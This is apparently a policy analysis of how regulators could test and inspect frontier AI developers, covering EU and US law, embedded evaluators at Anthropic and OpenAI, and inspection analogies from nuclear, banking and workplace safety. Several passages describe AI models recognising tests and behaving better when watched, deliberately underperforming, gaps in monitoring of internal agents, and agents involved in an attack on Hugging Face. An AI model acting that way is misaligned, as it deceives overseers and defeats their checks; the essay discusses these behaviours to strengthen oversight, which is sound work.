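If the NSA had issued its guidance the day before release, the same violation would have led to no fine. The bill sets no deadline for the guidance, so the size of the fine would depend partly on how fast officials work. A developer that gave access on time and was still waiting for guidance would apparently owe nothing, because it would not have broken the access rule. No one has to follow the guidance, but a developer that gives access late is fined until the NSA issues it. Basing the fine on how many days late the developer was would be simpler and fairer.

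Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could therefore release a closed model untested, wait for the notice and probably escape the fine by complying within a week. The developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded, but it might argue that it owes no fine because the fine applies to a model "controlled by that person".

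Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that in September Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced another bill, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

### Industry's objections

In its response to the April draft, CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, made the most detailed objections to the EU's rules on access. It called the access in the draft "unlimited" and "clearly disproportionate", and wanted the Commission to prefer APIs. It argued that going further would put extremely sensitive trade secrets at risk.

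The objection is weak for source code, which Article 92 mentions. It is stronger for weights, which the article does not mention and which are much more dangerous to lose. Even so, requiring evaluators to start with an API would often waste time. If the Office already suspects that a model has a hidden ability, weeks of queries may only produce more refusals. The final regulation uses a better test, which ties access to the purpose of the evaluation.

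CCIA Europe wanted model access to be a last resort. Article 92 supports this for compliance checks but not for investigations of systemic risk.

The association has a good point about logging. Developers of models with systemic risk must protect them against theft, and access logs are a basic way to detect it. If evaluators work without logs, the developer and the Commission may both be unable to tell who copied a file. The Commission also has a good reason for its rule, because the developer could see the test questions in the logs.

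The final text addresses some of the association's other complaints. Developers now have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, and they can object to an expert. Experts must commit to maintaining appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission did not require experts to delete sensitive material when they finish, which would have been sensible and imposed little burden. It also did not bar an expert from evaluating several competitors. Such a bar would reduce the risk of leaks but prevent the Office from using its most experienced evaluators to compare models.

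### Testing without taking the weights away

CCIA Europe suggested "controlled evaluation environments" to protect confidentiality while keeping logs. In the simplest version, evaluators work on the developer's machines. They can fine-tune a copy of the model and study its internals, but the weights stay on those machines. This suits the EU's rules well, because the Commission can demand the access that employees have, and employees already work this way.

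A limit on outgoing data would make theft difficult. If each weight takes two bytes, the example model occupies

(4 × 10^11) × 2 = 8 × 10^11 bytes, or 800 gigabytes.

Transcripts of several thousand test runs would usually fit in a few gigabytes. If the machine can send out only one gigabyte a day, evaluators could still export their results every evening, but copying the weights would take more than two years, or about 200 days if a thief compressed them to a quarter of their size.

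The developer could keep a security log of who connected, when, and how much data left, while only the evaluators keep the record of their questions and the model's answers. An independent party could hold a sealed copy of that record in case of a dispute. The regulation allows this compromise because the Commission can order logging to be turned off only as far as the evaluation requires.

Evaluators also have to know that they are testing the right model. A developer that controls the machine could, in principle, load a safer version. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from all the weights, would help because changing even one weight changes the hash. Evaluators would compute the hash at the start of the test and compare it with the hash of the model the company later releases. Software the developer controls could fake the result, so evaluators would need to run their own program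 on a machine they had checked.

Classified tests are harder to arrange, because officials won't want to put secret questions about weapons on a company's computer. The developer could instead bring the weights to an isolated government machine and watch officials erase them afterwards. Warner's bill requires a secure environment for the test-bed, but its testing section doesn't require deletion of the weights. Adding that requirement would remove a good reason for developers to resist the tests.

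### Models that recognise a test

Even complete access may not help if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's may be at least as good at this.

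A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in public use, for instance because its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like safety tests. The evaluators' results may then not show how the model will behave once the public is using it. Recognising a test does not by itself change the result, since a model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems.

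Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by copying real tasks, with working files, ordinary mistakes and no contrived opportunity to cause serious harm. Developers' records of customer use are the best material for this, though privacy law limits what developers can share. Evaluators can also use the model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers could not have done this with queries alone. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for the EU's power to inspect and change a system's state, even though suppressing such patterns can disturb other behaviour and probably doesn't remove every sign of a test.

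Fine-tuning helps when a model deliberately does badly on tests. If a model can break into a test network but pretends that it cannot, training it on successful examples will often bring the skill out. Fine-tuning works less well for finding out what a model would choose to do, because the training may change that choice.

### Short deadlines

Time limits how much a clean result can prove. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

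(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a model fails at a true rate of p per run, the chance of n clean runs falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n clean runs, evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose each run is a hacking task that takes an agent eight hours, and the developer provides enough computing power for 50 agents at a time. In 21 days the evaluators can complete 21 × 3 × 50, or 3,150 runs. If none shows misbehaviour, the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A model that performs a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave almost 1,000 times daily. With computing power for only five agents, the evaluators could show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 100, so the Commission's right to set minimum speeds and volumes matters as much as the deadline.

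These optimistic figures apply when the evaluators spend all three weeks on one test, nothing breaks, and the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In practice, the evaluators also have to set up the tools, repeat tests after the developer fixes a fault, and cover biological weapons as well as hacking.

A longer wait also has drawbacks, since each week of delay costs the developer revenue and leaves users without a model that may find flaws in their software before criminals do. An authority could reduce these drawbacks by testing earlier versions during training and using the final weeks to check what had changed. It could also continue testing after release, when evaluators can see how people use the model and what tools they connect to it. The EU's powers allow testing after release but guarantee no period before it, while Warner's bill guarantees 21 days before release but gives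 the NSA no express right to demand access again afterwards.

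## Inspection on the developer's premises

Officials can test a model for three weeks and still know little about how its developer uses it. Before the example model with 400 billion weights reaches the public, the company's engineers may run thousands of copies as agents, let some of them edit code or start training runs, and rely on automated monitors to catch misbehaviour. To find out whether the monitors work, officials have to examine them where they run. METR did this at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 because the companies invited it, whereas nuclear, banking and workplace inspectors have a legal right to enter.

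### What inspectors can learn on site

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before a release, and that they depend on its procedures as much as on the model. Suppose a developer's policy forbids the same agent from writing and approving a change to the training code. Inspectors could pick 20 agents at random, look up their permissions in the live system, and find three that can do both. No test of the model would have revealed this, because the fault is in the permissions.

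Running the best monitors on all activity is expensive, so developers watch most of it with cheap ones and keep the strong ones for riskier work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic unmonitored. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and monitors 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 a day go unmonitored. An inspector can check whether those tasks are spelling corrections or hacking exercises, which the percentage doesn't show.

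An alert also has to reach someone in time. If monitors raise 400 alerts a day and an automatic filter discards 350, inspectors can read a sample of the 350 to check whether any were serious. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the later stages of its process, in which software summarises alerts and people review them.

Engineers know things that nobody has written down, such as which check everyone skips when a deadline is close. They may tell an inspector informally what they haven't told their managers. But they may also speak guardedly, or move awkward conversations to a channel the inspector can't see, so inspectors need the logs as well.

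Much of this inspection could in principle happen remotely. For example, the developer could build a copy of its monitoring system and let outsiders attack that. But outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time. Remote access to sensitive systems also gives hackers another way in.

### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available for questions. Rein found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about and wrote a 26-page private report. Anthropic fixed one of the vulnerabilities within a day. According to METR (2026), none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report. Rein expected the monitoring to catch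 at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend), probably within days or weeks, but not all of them.

The finding was reassuring partly because the agents knew little about Anthropic's safeguards and were bad at planning attacks. Models have improved a great deal since March, so this part of the finding is probably out of date.

The exercise was a narrow pilot in which one person examined a subset of the systems. The published account does not mention any test of whether staff acted on alerts. Charnock and colleagues add that it describes no procedure for a case in which Anthropic declined to fix something. METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models.

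Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They worked on the premises for six days, analysing about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also analysed 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The agents were often unreliable and produced over a thousand pages of analysis that people could only spot-check, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’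 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, which is a concern when one of the questions is whether models hide what they do. An authority with its own secure computers could use an open-weight model as a check, though that model might be less capable.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with those issues. The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine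 OpenAI researchers.

The visit was originally scheduled to last two days. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set, and they revised the report substantially. If the visit had ended on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but an inspection should not depend on the inspected company's willingness to do so.

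### Longer stays

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic keeps the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

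OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their developer's control during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

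Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week stay is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results would be the most valuable to the public, because outsiders cannot test these models themselves. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings.

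Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

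*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish information from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives the company a say over its own staff's testimony, which would be hard to accept in an official inspection. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

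### Seven choices, and what a public authority would change

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors must settle. The table lists their recommendations and what would probably change if a public authority sent the inspectors under a statute.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | With a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | The statute sets the subjects, and officials can follow a suspicion beyond them if it allows |
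| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access that the company's own risk assessors have | Officials can compel answers and records, though staff may be more guarded |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | The authority decides, within its budget |
| When do they come? | They are always there, and investigate further after serious incidents | The developer cannot postpone a visit, and officials can arrive unannounced |
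| What terms apply? | A contract on access, security, independence and legal protection | Published rules, the same for every developer |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Secrecy and public-records laws decide, and may allow less |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board, and later a government body if those fail | The authority already knows, and can order changes if it has that power |

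The most important change is that developers could no longer refuse an inspection. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may commission one-off assessments when they expect a good result. An authority could also inspect companies that never commission an assessment.

Surprise visits are hard to arrange under a contract, because the developer needs time to vet people and prepare equipment. Inspectors who already have badges and laptops can join any team's meeting without notice. Keeping inspectors on site would therefore give an authority most of the benefit of unannounced visits with less burden on the company.

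Under a statute, engineers may be more guarded with officials who can fine the company, and those officials may know less about the systems than METR does. An authority could address the lack of expertise by holding the right of entry itself and bringing outside specialists.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to confirm or refute. This gives inspectors a clear task and makes the result easy to report. But an authority shouldn't rely on this method alone, because a company could avoid scrutiny of a weak area by making no claim about it.

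### Which AI laws let officials in

South Korea's AI Basic Act grants the clearest right of entry, but only for a suspected breach. It does not provide for routine inspections or a permanent presence on site.

In the EU, officials have a clearer right to on-site inspection for AI systems than for AI models. When they check systems, both national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office can inspect premises, and the EU's general rules on product safety let them arrive without notice. For models, the Office has no listed power to enter premises. Employee-level access might let its evaluators do much of the same work remotely, but it may not let them talk to the engineer who reviews alerts. The gap looks more like an oversight than a matter of principle, since the EU's Digital Services Act already lets the Commission inspect the offices of very large online platforms and ask for explanations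 of their algorithms.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no express right of entry. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but private auditors hired by the developers will conduct them. Senator Warner's bill would bring the model to the NSA instead of sending officials to the company.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It keeps at least two at each of the country's roughly 54 plants, more than a hundred in total. Specialist inspectors also visit from the NRC's regional offices.

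The operator must give the resident inspectors a rent-free office. NRC regulations entitle them to "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector typically starts the day by reading the control-room logs and the list of new faults, then attends the morning meeting and picks something to watch, such as the test of an emergency pump.

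Residents can stay at one plant for at most seven years, and NRC rules bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspect.

These inspectors missed one of the worst cases of damage at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. A stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. Signs of the leak had been building up for years. Rust-coloured deposits had formed on the lid, and air filters that should have lasted for weeks were clogging within days. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2004 that the inspectors on site knew about some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant.

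NRC headquarters made a separate mistake by letting the plant run until mid-February, although staff had wanted it shut for an inspection by the end of 2001. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Rotating resident inspectors does not address this kind of pressure, because the people who gave way to it did not work at the plant.

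AI inspectors have much less to go on than nuclear inspectors, who had decades of engineering experience to help them interpret a clogged filter. An agent that keeps requesting permissions it doesn't need could be a nuisance or a warning sign, and a long record of past incidents would help inspectors tell which.

### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. Its examiners have statutory power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and can question officers under oath. Federal law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At banks with more than $500 billion in assets, the OCC keeps examiners on site all the time.

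Examination teams at large banks are far bigger than inspection teams at nuclear plants. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. It normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. For a year after leaving the agency, certain senior examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised.

That same year JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. Traders in London made the bets for the bank's own investment office. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not noticed that some reports were missing or investigated when the traders repeatedly exceeded their risk limits. The examiners had the right to ask for anything, but they had tolerated the bank's resistance when they asked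 for detailed trading data.

JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 for each examiner. The ratio is worse at an AI developer if one counts agents, because a single experiment at OpenAI in July launched tens of thousands of them. Inspectors will have to rely on the developer's reports and on software for most of their work, as the OCC relied on reports. They should at least keep a list of the reports they expect and ask for any that don't arrive.

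### British health and safety inspectors

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) visit companies rather than being based at them. The HSE has roughly a thousand inspectors, who make about 14,000 planned inspections a year and also investigate accidents and complaints. Most workplaces can go for years without a visit.

Inspectors get their powers from section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An inspector can enter a workplace without a warrant at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can bring a police officer in case of serious obstruction, and other people whom the HSE has authorised. The inspector can take photographs and samples, test or dismantle a dangerous article, copy documents, order staff to leave things undisturbed, and require people to answer questions and sign a declaration that their answers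 are true. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them.

The protection for answers would suit AI engineers for the same reasons as confidential reporting, and the authority could still use their answers to find the logs. A power to order a developer to leave things undisturbed would be just as useful, because the developer can delete or overwrite the records of an agent's activity in seconds.

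The 1974 act sets no limit on how long an inspector may deal with the same company. Inspectors who visit occasionally have less chance to grow close to managers than resident inspectors do, but they find it harder to follow up. In May 2004 gas from a corroded underground pipe exploded at the ICL Plastics factory in Glasgow and killed nine people. Lord Gill's public inquiry found that the HSE had recommended digging up the pipe in 1988 but had failed to follow through. AI systems change much faster than buried pipes, so an inspector who returns to a developer after two years may find that the faulty system has been replaced by one with the same fault.

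### When American inspectors need a warrant

Congress could not copy section 20 unchanged, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the federal workplace safety agency's statute breached the amendment by allowing inspections without a warrant. The case began in 1975, when the owner of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho, refused to let an inspector into the working area without a warrant.

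The warrant is easier to get than one for a criminal search. The agency can get it without suspecting the company of anything, by showing a judge that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as one that selects workplaces by their industry's accident rate. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

Officials do not need a warrant if the company consents or in an emergency. They may also do without one in a closely regulated industry, on three conditions that the Court set out in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle scrapyard:

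- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without warrants are necessary to the regulatory scheme.
- The statute does the work of a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

Frontier AI might not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the category and said it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and scrapyards. AI developers currently face few rules in most states, and a handful of reporting duties is much less extensive than the detailed regulation of mines.

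The best precedent for inspecting AI developers without a warrant is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), about mines and quarries. The Court reasoned that an industry's age cannot be the only test, because the government could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. If Congress passed a detailed law on frontier models, with regular inspections and clear limits, a court could follow that reasoning. But it might not, and a legislature can easily avoid that risk by providing for warrants. A plan to inspect every large developer twice a year, in weeks drawn at random, would meet the *Barlow's* standard for a warrant and leave officials little room to harass a company they dislike.

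METR needed no warrant because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it in. They can also withdraw their agreement.

### Inspectors who grow too close

An inspector who works alongside a developer's engineers for years may come to see problems as they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to speak up within their own institution and who deferred to the banks because they depended on them for information and did not want to spoil the relationship.

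METR acknowledged the same pressure in a footnote to its report on OpenAI. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators again. These considerations affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment, so a ban on fees would not have removed the problem. A right of entry would remove much of it, because inspectors could return whatever they wrote.

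Commercial ties are a more obvious danger. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

Frequent rotation means that inspectors spend more of each posting learning. If learning a developer's systems takes six months, it uses up a quarter of a two-year posting but only 7 per cent of a seven-year one. Long postings make sense at nuclear plants because the plants change slowly and a resident inspector's knowledge stays useful for years. An AI developer may replace most of its monitoring within a year or two, so AI inspectors would lose less by moving often. Postings of two or three years, with an overlap between old and new staff, therefore seem a better starting point than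 seven.

A ban on joining the inspected company is harder to transfer to AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the ban could extend to the company's competitors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, this would close most of the field's best-paid jobs to departing inspectors, and an authority might have to pay them for the year they sit out. The authority could also assign off-site staff to review the resident inspectors' findings. This costs less and doesn't drive inspectors away, but the reviewers see only what the residents chose to write down.

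### Trade secrets and cost

Inspectors on site learn more secrets than testers who send queries, sometimes by overhearing conversations. Developers can reduce the risk by having inspectors work only on company laptops, logging what they open, and seating them away from teams not involved in the inspection. Banks that the European Central Bank inspects provide a lockable room and read-only access to their systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors who face strict limits on where they can work next could be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

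Companies also worry that inspections will produce evidence for lawsuits. An American court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could demand an assessor's notes too. A developer that admits assessors voluntarily therefore has a reason to keep them away from its worst problems, and it takes on a legal risk that a competitor that admits no one avoids. A duty to admit assessors that applied to every large developer would end that disadvantage.

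The public cost would be modest. If an authority kept six people at each of five developers, as METR does at Anthropic, it would need 30 inspectors. At $400,000 each for pay, vetting and support, they would cost

30 × $400,000 = $12 million a year.

That is more than the American testing center's whole budget but only about a seventh of AISI's. Analysing records costs extra. Investigating each of the five developers every quarter, on the scale of the OpenAI investigation, would take $8 million of computing a year (5 × 4 × $400,000), which the inspecting body would have to pay for unless the law made developers supply it.

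Funding for on-site inspection would probably be easier to find than qualified inspectors. METR, Apollo and Transluce already draw on a small pool of experts, and every researcher who moves into a developer's office leaves other testing undone. The main burden on developers is the time engineers spend answering questions and security staff spend setting up access. Nuclear operators bear a similar burden and also pay the NRC around $300 an hour for its inspectors' time. Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees.

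## Certification, licensed auditors and approval before release

Qualified inspectors are scarce, so some governments leave much of the checking to private firms and decide only which firms may do it. The firm usually issues a certificate or a signed report. The value of that document depends on what the firm vouches for and on whether the company under review can replace a strict firm with a lenient one.

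### What a certificate can attest

An outsider could sign any of these statements about the example model with 400 billion weights:

- A product built on the model meets a published standard.
- The developer has done what its own safety framework promises.
- The developer may release the model.

A product certificate needs a written standard, and none yet exists for hacking ability. A compliance audit can start at once because it checks the developer against a framework the developer has already written, but the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Approval to release requires someone to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is both a political and a technical judgement.

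In January 2025 Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's management procedures, so it provides almost no evidence about whether its models could help someone build a weapon. Customers can easily mistake this kind of certificate for one that covers the safety of the models themselves.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

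The AI Act provides for certificates for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices and lifts. The second is systems used in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, hiring, education and border control.

Most developers in the second group never meet an outside assessor. Article 43 divides the work as follows:

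| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Product that already needs an outside check | The body that checks the product also checks the AI requirements |
| Biometric system, if the developer fully applies recognised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric system | A notified body |
| System in the other seven areas, such as hiring | The developer |

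If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside check, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

A company can therefore sell software that rejects job applicants after signing its own declaration that the software complies. According to the act's preamble, outside assessment is limited "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience is mainly in product safety. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but certifiers will not gain experience with hiring software if no company is required to have it certified.

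When the law does require an outside body, the chain works like this:

1. Each member state names a notifying authority. This public office may not sell certification or advice itself.
2. A testing firm applies to the authority and shows that it has qualified staff, insurance and no stake in the systems it will assess. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence.
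3. The developer picks any notified body and sends it the technical documentation and a description of its quality management. The body can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it.
4. The body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for systems in the sensitive areas and five for products. The developer signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.
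5. The body audits the developer periodically and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The notifying authority can in turn suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

A notified body can demand access to a model's parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. The AI Office does not face this restriction when it evaluates a general-purpose model, although a fault in a biometric system may be just as hard to find in documents as one in a general-purpose model.

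The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the sensitive areas and August 2027 for products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. Without standards or common specifications, every developer of a biometric system would have needed a notified body, when few firms had been designated as one.

The breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, show how this kind of certification can fail. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the company's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced beforehand. The company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. The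 EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not expressly require any of them to be unannounced.

### Annual audits in Illinois and Washington

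Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They may never take place if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the bill bans new state obligations. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

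The bill has its own annual audit for large developers. Under the July U.S. House text, the developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it has "substantially complied" with its published framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

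Suppose the example developer commits in its framework to testing hacking ability before each release, and its engineers spend one afternoon on the test. If the framework sets no standard for thoroughness, the auditor may have to report compliance. The auditor can recommend better ways of following the framework, but the bill does not require an assessment of whether the framework itself is good enough.

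### Independent verification organisations

The bill adds a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for very large developers, its top tier. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate. It covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

A firm that wants a licence submits a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Once a developer hires a licensed firm, or IVO, the firm reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This prevents the developer from negotiating the wording before officials see it. OpenAI, by contrast, saw drafts of METR's report on the company.

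The developer has 14 days to reply with the corrections it has made or plans to make. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether these are enough, and the opinion goes to the Under Secretary. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. If it believes a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

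Except in an emergency, a developer can release a model over its IVO's objection. The bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misleads officials, but not to one that rejects the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Until then, an IVO's approval would be useful evidence but not a legal requirement for release.

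The standard is also loose. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If the IVO puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, the expected loss is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion,

and the model passes. At 5 per cent the expected loss is $25 billion, and it fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent risk with any confidence, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. The benefits would also go partly to the developer, while strangers might bear most of the loss.

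Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves this weighing to companies with a strong incentive to release. The objection is correct about the initial decision, but the IVO must do the same weighing independently. The group also objects that the ban on state rules would start immediately, while the private market for verification takes years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence on 1 January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as July 2029. The compliance audits would start sooner, in January 2028, because they do not depend on licences.

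Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill licenses competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) and lets them improve their methods instead of writing a single test into law. It also praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

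The threat of revocation would be almost the only pressure on an IVO to be careful. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might not enter the market, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But the bill goes further than necessary, since a cap on damages would also limit that risk and still let victims sue over negligence.

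Competition may not develop as Fathom hopes. Perhaps five or six companies would need an IVO, and an IVO with two clients cannot easily afford to lose one. If only three IVOs exist, the Under Secretary will hesitate to close one because its clients would lose their assessor. The sponsors apparently see the danger, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are from the industry.

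### China's assessment and filing

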